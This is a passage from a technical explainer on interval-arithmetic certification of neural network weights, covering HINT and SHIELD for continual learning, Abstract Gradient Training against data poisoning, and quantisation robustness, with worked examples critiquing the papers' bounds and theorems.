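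Wołczyk and colleagues propose two ways around the problem. One is to freeze the running statistics after the first task, which preserves the guarantee but makes later tasks use a scale suited to the first task's data. The other is to use layer normalisation or group normalisation, which calculate the mean and standard deviation from a single example, across a whole layer or within groups of channels. These methods store no averages that later training could shift.

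A guarantee is possible with these substitutes, but the bounds may be loose. Suppose layer normalisation receives two signals, one in [0.9, 1.1] and the other in [1.9, 2.1]. With only two signals, the smaller always becomes −1 and the larger always becomes 1. Interval arithmetic calculates the steps separately:

- The mean lies in [1.4, 1.6].
- The first signal minus the mean lies in [−0.7, −0.3], and the second minus the mean in [0.3, 0.7].
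- The standard deviation therefore lies in [0.3, 0.7].
- Dividing gives [−2.33, −0.43] for the first signal, although its true value is always −1.

The dependency problem arises again here because the same signals appear in the mean, the difference and the standard deviation. A formula for the whole operation could give tighter bounds than bounding each step separately. A network with many such layers would need such a formula, because otherwise each layer would loosen the bounds further, on top of the wrapping effect.

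### Is the limit inherent?

For input boxes, theorists have largely ruled out the possibility that poor results arise because interval arithmetic can certify only networks too simple for difficult tasks. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier result, the interval universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a network whose interval bounds over every input box come as close as one likes to the function's true range over that box. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and uses very large numbers, while real computers round results and can store only a limited range of values.

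Hwang and colleagues proved a version for floating-point arithmetic. For any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, there is a network whose interval bounds exactly match the function's range, once the function's values are rounded to numbers the computer can store. The theorem covers most activation functions in practical use. It also covers networks with no activation function, because rounding is non-linear. So for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a neural network that makes the same predictions and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic.

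In practice, networks fall far short of this. Hwang and colleagues note that the best ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best provably robust ones reach less than 63%. The theorems prove that suitable networks exist, not that gradient descent will find them.

In 2021, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid requirement on how it should treat the boxes around those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. This is compatible with universal approximation, where the network is chosen to suit a given target function. In their theorem, the network is fixed first, and the requirement is then chosen to be one that interval arithmetic cannot prove for that network.

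All these theorems concern boxes of inputs and networks with fixed weights. For boxes of weights, a scaling argument shows that the power to represent functions is not the obstacle. In the earlier two-layer example, every weight has a radius of 0.1 and interval bounds guarantee the correct class a lead of 0.705. Multiplying all the weights and radii by ten makes the hidden signals ten times as large and the logits a hundred times as large, so the guaranteed lead becomes 70.5 with a radius of 1.

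The same trick works for any ReLU network without biases that classifies its training images correctly with no ties. It also works for networks with biases, if the biases in later layers get larger multipliers. Interval bounds certify all the images at a small enough radius, and multiplying the weights can then make that radius arbitrarily large. But the network gains no room to learn, because the enlarged box contains the same classifiers as the small one. Room to learn depends on how far the weights can move relative to their own size, and on whether those movements include a solution to a task whose data nobody has seen yet.

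## 2024 to 2025: HINT moves the boxes into a smaller space

InterContiNet gives every weight its own interval, about 480,000 in its MNIST network, while HINT uses only a few dozen intervals per task, or at most a few hundred. *HyperInterval* (Krukowski, Ksiażek and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method under that name, and Krukowski and colleagues published it as HINT in *Information Sciences* in 2025.

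HINT represents each task by an embedding, a list of 24 to 700 numbers, depending on the benchmark. A second network, the hypernetwork, takes an embedding and outputs all the weights of the target network, which classifies the images. *Continual learning with hypernetworks* (von Oswald, Henning and colleagues, 2019) had already used this arrangement to reduce forgetting, with a single point as each task's embedding. To preserve what was learned on an old task, the hypernetwork only has to keep producing the same weights for that task's embedding, which can be checked without old images.

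### From a box of embeddings to a box of weights

HINT replaces the single point with a box of embeddings. The hypernetwork's own weights are ordinary numbers, so the box passes through it by the centre-radius rule, just as a box of altered images passes through a classifier. The hypernetwork outputs a weight box for the target network, and the endpoint rule then gives an interval for each logit.

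Suppose the embedding is one number e between −1 and 1, and the hypernetwork produces two weights:

w₁ = 1 + 0.1e and w₂ = −1 + 0.1e.

The weight box is [0.9, 1.1] × [−1.1, −0.9]. If the target network multiplies its input by w₁, applies a ReLU and multiplies by w₂, then an input of 1 gives the output w₁w₂ = 0.01e² − 1. This lies between −1 and −0.99 for every embedding in the box. The bounds computed from the weight box are [−1.21, −0.81], which is 40 times as wide, because the box also contains pairs of weights that the hypernetwork can never produce. With 24 embedding dimensions and hundreds of thousands of weights, the hypernetwork can produce almost none of the settings in the weight box, though the bounds are still sound.

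HINT's boxes are in a small space, but its hypernetwork is large. For Split MNIST, the target network has two layers of 400 units, with about 475,000 weights. The hypernetwork has two hidden layers of 75 units and a separate output for each of those weights. Each output needs 75 incoming weights and a bias, so the hypernetwork's last layer alone has about 36 million parameters.

### The loss and the penalty on old tasks

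HINT trains the hypernetwork and the current task's embedding together, with the loss

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss + β × penalty.

The first two terms follow Gowal and colleagues, except that the ordinary loss uses the midpoints of the logit intervals. These midpoints differ slightly from the logits of the network at the centre of the box. In the running two-layer example, the midpoint of the first logit's interval is 1.53, and the central network's first logit is 1.5.

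Unlike InterContiNet, HINT can therefore use the worst-case loss to move the weights themselves towards values with tighter bounds. In practice, the worst-case loss often had little influence. Krukowski and colleagues set κ to 1 − 0.00005 × the number of training steps, reaching its minimum of 0.5 after 10,000 steps. Training on Split MNIST lasted only 2,000 steps per task, so κ fell only to 0.9 and the worst-case loss never had a weighting above 0.1.

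HINT keeps the embedding box from shrinking to a point by making its radii add up to a fixed number γ. Training can divide this total unequally between the dimensions but cannot reduce it. The weight box can still shrink, because the hypernetwork can become insensitive to its input. If it produced w₁ = 1 + 0.0001e, for example, the weight would barely move as the embedding e covered its whole interval. Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that the weight intervals tend to be short, but they checked two trained networks, for Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, and found no interval that had collapsed to a point.

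The penalty protects the old tasks. Before training on a new task, HINT saves a copy of the hypernetwork. During training, it sums the squared differences between the weights that the saved and current versions produce for each earlier task. It does this at three embeddings per task: the centre of the box, the corner where every coordinate is lowest and the corner where every coordinate is highest. A box with 24 dimensions has nearly 17 million corners, and the penalty covers only two of them. If the user will know the task at test time, the penalty covers only the centre.

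The penalty discourages weight changes but does not prevent them. With β = 0.01, as in most of the experiments, moving all 475,000 weights of the MNIST network by 0.0001 adds only about 0.00005 to the loss. By the estimates in the previous section, changes of that size in a single layer of width 400 could shift an output by 0.25 in the worst case.

The main difference from InterContiNet is that HINT's weight box for an old task moves whenever the hypernetwork changes, and the old bound does not cover the new position. InterContiNet's old bounds stay valid because its boxes are nested.

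### Why the boxes always overlap

With a separate embedding for each task, HINT effectively keeps a separate target network for each task. It can also look for one set of weights that serves all of them. For this purpose Krukowski and colleagues give every coordinate the same radius and restrict where the centres can go. If M is the number of dimensions and a is a number that training can adjust freely, then

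centre = (γ/M) × cos(a)

radius = γ/M.

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the centre is never further from zero than the radius. Every interval therefore contains zero, and every box contains the all-zero embedding. Krukowski and colleagues prove the overlap by considering the two most distant centres possible, whose intervals touch only at zero.

For Split MNIST, the HINT paper used γ = 15 and M = 24, giving a radius of 0.625. If the cosine for one coordinate is 0.8 for the first task and −0.6 for the second, the two intervals are [−0.125, 1.125] and [−1, 0.25], which overlap in [−0.125, 0.25]. After the last task, HINT takes the centre of the region common to all the boxes, which the paper calls the universal embedding, and feeds it to the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork then generates a single target network, after which the user can discard the hypernetwork.

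One hypernetwork processes all the embedding boxes, so any embedding that lies in all of them produces a network that lies in every task's weight box. This removes the risk that a few mismatched weights separate two boxes.

The formula alone guarantees the overlap, whatever the tasks are. For example, if the second task uses the same images as the first but swaps the two labels, no single network can perform both tasks, yet their embedding boxes still overlap. The lemma therefore can't be used to predict how accurate the shared network will be. Krukowski and colleagues call the cosine formula a nesting method, but it does not place any box inside another.

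### Accuracy with separate and shared weights

HINT's highest scores come from the task-incremental setting, where the user supplies the task and the hypernetwork produces weights for that task. All the figures in the table are observed test accuracies.

| Benchmark, task known | HINT's target network | Embedding dimensions | HINT | InterContiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | two layers of 400 units | 72 | 99.75% | 98.93% |
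| Split CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | AlexNet with batch normalisation | 48 | 90.91% | 72.64% |
| Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | AlexNet with batch normalisation | 24 | 79.23% | 42.0% |
| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ResNet-18 with batch normalisation | 48 | 77.46% | not tested |
| TinyImageNet, 40 tasks | ResNet-18 with batch normalisation | 700 | 66.10% | not tested |

ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with 18 layers. On the ten-task version of CIFAR-100, HINT scored slightly higher than the best earlier method in its comparison, which scored 76.38%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, HINT scored almost five points below the best method.

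HINT and InterContiNet differ in several ways besides the size of the space, so HINT's large gains on CIFAR do not show that intervals work better in a smaller space. HINT's AlexNet has batch normalisation, which InterContiNet's could not use. HINT also gives each task its own weights throughout the network, while InterContiNet's tasks share everything except the output layer. Finally, HINT's AlexNet and ResNet-18 used a simplified calculation that does not give sound bounds.

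Other results suggest that much of HINT's accuracy comes from the hypernetwork. The original hypernetwork method, without intervals, scored 99.79% on Split MNIST, about the same as HINT. On Permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed order, it scored 97.57% and HINT scored 97.78%. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* reported that Learning without Forgetting, using an AlexNet without batch normalisation, scored 93.03% on Split CIFAR-10, higher than HINT's 90.91%.

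Using a single set of weights for every task is a harder test and closer to the original aim of finding a setting that suits them all. The shared network averaged 88.61% on Permuted MNIST and 78.80% on Split MNIST, although the Split MNIST result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 5.4 points). On a five-task version of Split CIFAR-100, with 20 classes per task, the best scores were only 14% to 15%. If the network only has to choose among the 20 classes in a task, guessing would score 5%. Krukowski and colleagues report that the network learned the first task but had difficulty with the later ones, and suggest that this benchmark may be too hard for one universal embedding.

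HINT's scores without task information are hard to compare with InterContiNet's. The 2024 version of the paper compared HINT's 77.02% on Split CIFAR-10 with InterContiNet's class-incremental score of 19.07%. The 2025 version describes the same shared-weight procedure as domain-incremental. In that setting, guessing scores 50% and InterContiNet reached 69.48%, so HINT's advantage is probably closer to 8 points than to 58. HINT also used a ResNet-18 for that result. Two tables in the 2025 version give different class-incremental scores, so they are a poor basis for ranking the methods.

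HINT can also infer which task an image belongs to. It generates every task's network, runs the image through each and picks the task with the most confident prediction, meaning the one with the lowest entropy. Krukowski and colleagues expected the right task to have narrower logit intervals as well, so they added a factor to the entropy to reflect this. But the factor in the 2024 version divides by the interval's width, which gives narrower intervals a higher score even though the method picks the lowest. The factor made almost no difference on Split MNIST, where accuracy was 55.37% with it and 55.38% without it.

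### A relaxation that checks two networks

For AlexNet and ResNet-18, Krukowski and colleagues do not propagate intervals through the target network at all. They use what they call interval relaxation, which has three steps:

1. Run the target network with every weight at its lower end.
2. Run it again with every weight at its upper end.
3. For each logit, take the smaller of the two results as the lower bound and the larger as the upper bound.

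Each run is an ordinary forward pass, so the target network can include standard batch normalisation. The method is also fast because it needs only two passes. But it evaluates just two corners of the weight box, and neither is necessarily the worst.

The small target network from earlier provides a counterexample. The input is 1, the first weight lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the second in [−1.1, −0.9]. The two runs give

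all weights at their lower ends: 0.9 × (−1.1) = −0.99

all weights at their upper ends: 1.1 × (−0.9) = −0.99.

The relaxation therefore gives −0.99 as the only possible output. The true range is [−1.21, −0.81], and its ends come from the two corners that the relaxation leaves out.

The hypernetwork can sometimes produce the skipped corners. For example, it might produce w₁ = 1 + 0.1e and w₂ = −1 − 0.1e, which gives the same weight box as before. At e = −1 the target network's weights are 0.9 and −0.9 and its output is −0.81, while at e = 1 they are 1.1 and −1.1 and its output is −1.21. These two networks are the skipped corners, and both come from embeddings inside the box. No embedding produces the two networks that the relaxation tests, with weights (0.9, −1.1) and (1.1, −0.9).

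Narrower weight intervals reduce the absolute error, but the result is still not a bound. If both intervals shrink to a radius of 0.001, the relaxation still gives a single value, −0.999999, while the true range has a width of 0.004. In deeper networks, changes to many weights can add up if their signs match the signs of the paths to the output. Moving every weight in the same direction rarely does this, because the paths have mixed signs.

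HINT therefore trained its larger networks without a sound bound on the worst-case loss, so that loss cannot support a claim about every network in the box. It may still have acted as regularisation by encouraging the hypernetwork to give similar results at both ends of the intervals. Krukowski and colleagues describe the intervals as a regularisation technique when the task is known. Only the fully connected networks for the MNIST benchmarks used interval arithmetic throughout, and the paper reports no certified accuracy for those either.

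### What the non-forgetting theorem assumes

HINT also has a theorem about forgetting, which applies to the region where the embedding boxes overlap. The theorem assumes that, with the hypernetwork as it stands after the last task, the target network's output for every image in every task is arbitrarily close to a label across that task's whole embedding box. If this holds, the networks in the overlap perform every task equally well.

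An error below every positive number is zero, so the condition requires perfect outputs. A network that ends in a softmax cannot meet it, because a softmax never assigns any class a probability of exactly 1. The outputs also only have to match some label from the task, not necessarily the right one, so a network that labels every image "0" would satisfy the condition.

Replacing this condition with a realistic one, such as 90% certified accuracy across each box, would fix both problems. The conclusion would then follow at once, since the overlap lies inside every box and anything that holds throughout a box also holds in any part of it. (The proof in the 2024 version takes a longer route and relies on an equality that is false in general, though the conclusion does not need it.)

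A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes the final hypernetwork's boxes for old tasks still work well after all the later training. A guarantee against forgetting should prove this, but the theorem does not show that training will achieve it. That depends on the penalty, which compares at most three embeddings per task.

The penalty did not always prevent forgetting. In a test with 100 Permuted MNIST tasks, later training significantly lowered accuracy on earlier tasks, although none fell to chance. Each task had its own embedding, so the drops in accuracy came from changes in the hypernetwork and not from a conflict over shared weights.

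A user could still get a guarantee for a fully connected network by rerunning the interval calculation with the final hypernetwork, but this requires the old data. Without that data, the user could save each task's certified weight box and later check that the hypernetwork's new box still lies inside it. For the Split MNIST network, this would mean storing nearly a million numbers per task, which would lose much of the benefit of a compact embedding.

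### SHIELD: hypernetworks and altered images

*SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) also combines a hypernetwork with intervals, but its aim is to train a network that learns a sequence of tasks and resists adversarial examples. Each task's embedding is a single point, so the hypernetwork produces ordinary weights. The intervals surround the input images, as in the work of Gowal and colleagues. A SHIELD certificate covers all small alterations of an image for one fixed network. It does not cover a range of weights, so it gives no guarantee against forgetting.

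The loss combines ordinary and worst-case cross-entropy with the same kind of penalty on the hypernetwork. SHIELD adds a technique called Interval MixUp, which trains on blends of two images. If a blend takes a share λ from the first image and 1 − λ from the second, its box has the radius

|2λ − 1| × ε.

A blend of 80% and 20% has a radius of 0.6ε, and an even blend has a radius of zero. The boxes are largest near real images and shrink to points halfway between them, where the label is most ambiguous. The loss weights the first image's label by λ and the second's by 1 − λ. Krukowski and colleagues say that shrinking the boxes this way mitigates the wrapping effect. The intervals are smaller during training, but their growth per layer depends on the weights, and a test image still needs a box with the full radius.

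#### Is interval batch normalisation sound?

SHIELD includes a version of batch normalisation for intervals. For each signal, it computes a single mean and standard deviation from the lower and upper bounds of every image in the batch. It then uses them to rescale all the bounds, and swaps each lower and upper bound if the layer's learned scale is negative. *SHIELD* (2026), the supplement to the version in the Findings of the CVPR computer vision conference, gives the same procedure.

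This calculation is exact for each signal if the network uses stored averages at test time and those averages stay fixed for each task. The published description does not specify which statistics the network uses at test time.

The calculation is unsound if the mean and standard deviation come from the batch itself. Suppose a batch has two images, and a signal lies in [0.9, 1.1] for the first and [4, 6] for the second. As in the earlier layer normalisation example, the true results are always −1 and 1 (ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero). SHIELD's list is 0.9, 1.1, 4 and 6, with mean 3 and standard deviation about 2.12. The first interval becomes [−0.99, −0.90], which excludes the true value, −1. Unsound intervals are acceptable during training, because a separate calculation can certify the finished network, but a certificate computed this way would not be valid.

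#### Does robustness survive later tasks?

According to a theorem in SHIELD, a certified image remains certified after further training of the hypernetwork if no logit changes by more than half the margin. The margin is the lowest logit of the right class anywhere in the box around the image, minus the highest logit of any other class there.

The condition measures the change only at the unaltered image, while the certificate must hold throughout the box. Suppose the input is a single number, x = 0, and the box is [−0.1, 0.1]. The right class has logit 1 + wx and the other class has logit 0. With w = 0, the margin is 1. If later training changes w to 20, the logit at x = 0 is still 1, so the measured change is zero and the condition holds. At x = −0.1, however, the right class now has logit −1, so the classification is wrong. The theorem would be correct if it used the largest change anywhere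 in the box, and if the logits in the margin were interval bounds for the old network and exact values for the new one.

Krukowski and colleagues found that the condition held for 97.7% of initially certified images on Permuted MNIST, 95.6% on Rotated MNIST (whose tasks rotate the digits by different angles) and 99.0% on Split CIFAR-100. The logits for unaltered images therefore changed little, but this does not prove that the images remained certified. Rerunning the interval calculation after the last task is a better test, and this is easy with SHIELD because the hypernetwork can regenerate each old network. Krukowski and colleagues also plotted certified accuracy calculated from interval bounds, and reported that it was close to ordinary accuracy with Interval MixUp.

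#### Accuracy under attack

The main comparison is with Double Gradient Projection (DGP), an earlier method that restricts the directions in which training can change the weights. The table shows average accuracy after the last task when the task is known and Interval MixUp is used. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Benchmark | SHIELD's target network | SHIELD, unaltered images | SHIELD, AutoAttack | DGP, unaltered images | DGP, AutoAttack |
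|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | two layers of 256 units | 98.0% | 80.1% | 97.6% | 81.6% |
| Rotated MNIST | two layers of 256 units | 98.3% | 82.9% | 98.1% | 81.6% |
| Split CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | reduced AlexNet | 67.5% | 63.1% | 67.2% | 36.6% |
| Split miniImageNet, 10 tasks | ResNet-18 | 62.7% | 57.9% | 44.8% | 32.1% |

SHIELD is about as accurate as DGP on the digits and much more accurate on the photographs. These accuracies were measured against particular attacks and are not certified. The training boxes were also small. On the MNIST benchmarks ε was 0.01, a tenth of the smallest value that Gowal and colleagues used for those images, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.005, or about 1.3 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. A simpler one-step attack reduced SHIELD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 46.5%, slightly below DGP's 48.0%. Krukowski and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch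 between the size of that attack and the ε used in training.

Replacing the hypernetwork with elastic weight consolidation, while keeping the interval training, reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 98.0% to 58.8% on Permuted MNIST and from 67.5% to 16.0% on Split CIFAR-100. As in HINT, separate weights for each task prevent much of the forgetting.

SHIELD was much less accurate without task information, when it chose the network with the most confident prediction. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 23.1% on Split CIFAR-100 and 19.2% on Split miniImageNet, and AutoAttack reduced this to 15.2% and 12.7%. A certificate for one task's network does not cover this choice, because an altered image could make the wrong task's network more confident, and SHIELD would then use it.

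## 2024 to 2025: bounding the weights a tampered training run could reach

InterContiNet and HINT train a weight box with the goal of keeping the networks inside it accurate. Interval arithmetic can also produce a box that bounds the weights training could have reached if an attacker altered some of the training data.

Such attacks are called data poisoning. Some aim to make a model perform worse overall, and others to make it fail on particular inputs. A backdoor attack trains the model to misbehave only when an input contains a chosen pattern, such as a traffic cone beside the road. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training, which computes a box that contains the final weights of every training run the attacker could cause. If every network in the box classifies an image correctly, no permitted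 attack can produce a network that misclassifies it. In 2025, Sosnin and colleagues extended the method to the removal of training data and to privacy.

The guarantee covers an attacker who alters up to n examples in every batch, the group of examples used for one update. It assumes that the attacker can't change the starting weights, the order of the data, the learning rate or the number of steps.

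### One update

Before training, the box is a single point, the starting weights. Each update then has four steps:

1. Propagate each example in the batch through the current box, to get intervals for all the signals and logits. If the attacker may alter inputs slightly, the input is an interval too.
2. Bound each example's gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change it calls for in each weight. Ordinary training computes gradients by working backwards from the loss, multiplying by weights, incoming signals and the slopes of the ReLUs. Interval products replace the ordinary ones, and a ReLU's slope becomes [0, 1] if its input could have either sign.
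3. Bound the average gradient over the batch, allowing for the worst n alterations.
4. Enlarge the box. Training subtracts the learning rate times the average gradient, so

new lower end = old lower end − learning rate × highest average gradient

new upper end = old upper end − learning rate × lowest average gradient.

If the old box contained every reachable setting of the weights, so does the new one. By induction, this holds until the end of training.

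The third step depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose that, for one weight, the gradients of four examples are exactly −1, 0, 2 and 3, so their average is 1. Removing the example with gradient −1 raises the average to 5/3, and removing the one with gradient 3 lowers it to 1/3. If the attacker can instead replace an example with anything, the new gradient could be arbitrarily large, so training must clip every gradient to a fixed range. With a range of −3 to 3, one replacement can move the average to between −0.5 and 2. If the attacker can only alter examples slightly, the method adds up the n largest changes that altered examples could make to the sum of the gradients.

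The method chooses a set of examples separately for each weight. A real attacker has to pick one set for the whole network, so the box that bounds the weights is larger than necessary.

Flipped labels are especially damaging to the bounds in classification. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus 1 for the labeled class, and the predicted probability for any other class. Flipping a label therefore shifts the gradient by 1 for both classes involved, however little the inputs can change. On a small two-class problem, Sosnin and colleagues found that five flipped labels per batch loosened the bounds about as much as 200 slightly altered inputs.

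### How the box grows

The fourth step widens each weight's interval by the learning rate times the width of its gradient interval. The box can therefore never shrink, even if later batches are clean.

Suppose a model has one weight w and predicts wx. Each batch has ten examples, all with input 1 and label 1, and an attacker may change one label per batch by up to 1. The average label then lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The loss is squared error, so the average gradient is 2(w − average label). Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

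At the first update the gradient lies in [−2.2, −1.8], so w moves to somewhere in [0.18, 0.22]. At the second, the lowest possible gradient is 2(0.18 − 1.1) = −1.84 and the highest is 2(0.22 − 0.9) = −1.36. The new ends are

0.18 + 0.136 = 0.316 and 0.22 + 0.184 = 0.404.

| Updates | Weight without tampering | True range under attack | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | [0.18, 0.22] | [0.18, 0.22] |
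| 2 | 0.36 | [0.32, 0.40] | [0.32, 0.40] |
| 5 | 0.67 | [0.61, 0.74] | [0.52, 0.82] |
| 10 | 0.89 | [0.80, 0.98] | [0.37, 1.41] |
| 20 | 0.99 | [0.89, 1.09] | [−2.75, 4.72] |

The true range converges because each update replaces w with 0.8w + 0.2 × average label, which shrinks any earlier deviation by a fifth. The interval calculation treats the old weight and the same weight inside the gradient as unrelated, so each update increases the earlier width by a fifth. This is the dependency problem again, and it compounds with every step.

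If a positive prediction means the right class, the guarantee holds while the lower end of its interval is above zero. The lower end is highest after six updates, at 0.54, and falls below zero at the thirteenth. Further training improves the real model, but the guarantee is lost. Larger batches make the guarantee last longer because one altered label then matters less, but increasing the batch size from ten examples to 100 only extends it to the twenty-sixth update.

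Sosnin and colleagues measured how loose the bounds were on a problem small enough to solve exactly. They trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 points for 14 updates and allowed the attacker to flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten intervals.

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact solver, one update at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
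| Linear approximation, all 14 updates together | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact solver, all 14 updates together | 15.3 | 3,240 seconds |

They also tried every possible flip and found that each end of the intervals in the last row was reached by some flip, so the interval box is 22 times too wide. Solving each update exactly removes less than half of the excess width. Most of the rest arises between updates, because storing only a box discards the relations between the weights and lets the imagined attacker flip a different label at each update.

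The exact approach doesn't extend to large networks, because the solver needs a copy of all the weights for every update. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) also uses this kind of exact formulation, called mixed-integer bilinear programming, to certify training on altered data.

### Poisoning, unlearning and privacy

To certify a trained model against poisoning, the user computes its certified accuracy on test images over the final box of weights. For a backdoor attack, the user also replaces each test image with an interval that covers the trigger pattern. Interval arithmetic loosens the bounds twice, first when computing the box and again when checking it.

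Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model, for instance when someone withdraws consent. The obvious method is to retrain without the examples, but this takes a lot of computation. If the box accounts for removing up to n examples and every network in it gives an input the same class, retraining without those examples would not change that class. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a system could stay online after deletion requests as long as it certifies every answer in this way and the number of requests stays below n. They acknowledge that this isn't unlearning in the usual sense. The weights still reflect the deleted data, and the certificate covers only the predicted class, not the model's confidence in it.

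Differential privacy requires that replacing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, sometimes with a small allowance for failure. One way to achieve it is to add random noise to each prediction. In a two-class problem with outputs 0 and 1, the standard method needs a lot of noise because it allows for one person's data flipping any answer. Most answers are more stable than that. If the box proves that an answer stays the same under any n replacements in the training data, the noise can shrink in proportion to e^(−βn), where β is at most ε/6.

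For ε = 2 and an answer certified for 15 replacements, the noise has a scale of 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the standard method. It would flip the answer about 1.3% of the time instead of 18%. In tests on three two-class problems, the smaller noise kept accuracy close to its noise-free level at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed.

An upper bound on this measure of stability, called smooth sensitivity, may not be enough to guarantee privacy, although Sosnin and colleagues state that any upper bound can set the amount of noise. The theory they rely on, published by Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith in 2007, also requires the scale of the noise to change by no more than a factor of e^β when one person's data change. Otherwise the noise itself reveals information. The exact smooth sensitivity meets this requirement, but a loose bound on it may not. For example,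 if the intervals certify an answer for 15 replacements with one dataset and for only five with a dataset that differs in one person's data, the scale changes by a factor of 28, when the limit for ε = 2 is 1.4.

### What the experiments trained

The larger experiments all used interval-based bounds, and in some, linear bounds tightened the forward pass. The table shows how much of each model trained under the bounds, and for how long. The numbers of updates follow from the dataset and batch sizes.

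| Task | Part trained under the bounds | Examples per batch | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use (predicting a number) | whole network, one hidden layer of 50 units | 10,000 | about 200 |
| MNIST, ten digits | linear classifier on 32 features | 60,000 | 3 |
| OCTMNIST, normal or abnormal retinal scans | dense layer of a small convolutional network | 6,000 | at most 34 |
| Steering angle from a camera image | three hidden dense layers and the output of a convolutional network | 10,000 | at most 8 |
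| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | one hidden layer of 100 units on fixed GPT-2 features | 40,000 | 3 |

None of these runs trained a whole convolutional network under the bounds. The longest run used the smallest neural network, with about 650 weights. Its bounds on the error were still informative when the attacker could slightly alter every example in each batch, but wider or deeper networks had looser bounds. Sosnin and colleagues give no general limit on the number of updates before the bounds become vacuous. They say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, and that problems with more than two classes are harder because the interval bounds on multi-class cross-entropy are particularly loose.

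Sosnin and colleagues had to simplify the problem heavily to handle MNIST's ten classes. Since the attacker could change only labels, they could safely compress each image to 32 numbers before training. They then trained a linear model with about 330 weights for three steps on the full dataset. Its certified accuracy was higher than that of randomised smoothing, an earlier method for linear models, only when the attacker could flip just a few labels. Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote, gave stronger guarantees in every case. It needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

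For the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues first trained the network without images of drusen, the rarest of three abnormalities. They then added those images, assumed that an attacker might have altered some of them, and trained only the dense layer. Half of each batch of 6,000 showed drusen. If the certified accuracy is below the accuracy before this second stage, the guarantee can't rule out that the new data made the model worse. When only labels were altered, the certified accuracy fell to that earlier level at about 600 altered examples per batch, or 20% of the drusen images. When only pixels were altered, it fell to that level at about 500 examples and a change of 0.02 per pixel.

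The same network had little protection against backdoors. Even with clean training data, letting an attacker change each pixel of the test image by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy below 50%, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

The steering network, PilotNet, was first trained on five videos and then fine-tuned on a sixth with difficult lighting. Fine-tuning lowered its error on the new video, but the guaranteed upper limit on that error rose with the number of labels the attacker could alter, and rose faster when each label could change by more.

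Sosnin and colleagues say that the method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but their timings per update range from 1.3 times as long for the steering network to almost ten times as long for the retinal scans.

They also compared the box with simulated attacks on the electricity model. The attacked weights stayed close to their normal path, while the box extended much further from it. This agrees with the exact results on the small problem, though it doesn't measure exactly how loose the box is.

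### Boxes for rounded weights

Quantisation also changes weights, by rounding a finished network's numbers to fewer bits. If the permitted values are 0.2 apart, rounding to the nearest one moves a weight by at most 0.1, so a weight box with radius 0.1 contains every network this rounding could produce. In the running two-layer example, interval bounds guaranteed that the right class leads by at least 0.705 everywhere in a box of that size, so rounding the weights this coarsely cannot change the answer. If the hardware also rounds the signals between layers, each signal's interval must widen by the largest rounding error.

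*Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the largest difference between a network and any of its quantised versions when the rounding intervals are no larger than ε. The bounds cover rounding of inputs, weights and signals, over a finite set of examples. One version of the method solves an optimisation problem with products of unknowns, and a faster one uses interval bound propagation during training. The guarantee covers a family of rounding schemes, so the user does not have to choose one before training.

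They tested several architectures on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and obtained non-trivial accuracy guarantees for several of them. Training on the interval bounds made the networks significantly more robust to rounding.

Rounding weights to eight bits can be harmless in practice but impossible to certify without special training, as a rough calculation shows. In an untrained layer of width 400 with standard initialisation, nearly all the weights lie between −0.21 and 0.21. Eight bits divide that range into 255 steps, so rounding moves a weight by up to 0.0008. By the earlier estimates for such networks, rounding one layer could shift an output of the next by about 2 in the worst case, more than the output's typical size of 1.4. If the rounding errors are effectively random, the shift is only about 0.02.

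Other work on quantisation certifies a different property, robustness to altered inputs. A network proved robust in this sense can lose that robustness when its numbers are rounded, so Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, train and certify the quantised network itself, with intervals around its inputs. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) trains networks to keep their certified robustness after quantisation or after pruning, which removes some weights.

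## Late 2025: finding the largest safe box and projecting updates onto it

Abstract Gradient Training computes a box containing all the weights a tampered training run could reach. In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (December 2025, revised 2026), Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead start with a network that already works and search for the largest box around its weights in which every network still meets a given requirement. Any later update, whatever method produced it, also meets the requirement as long as each weight stays in its interval.

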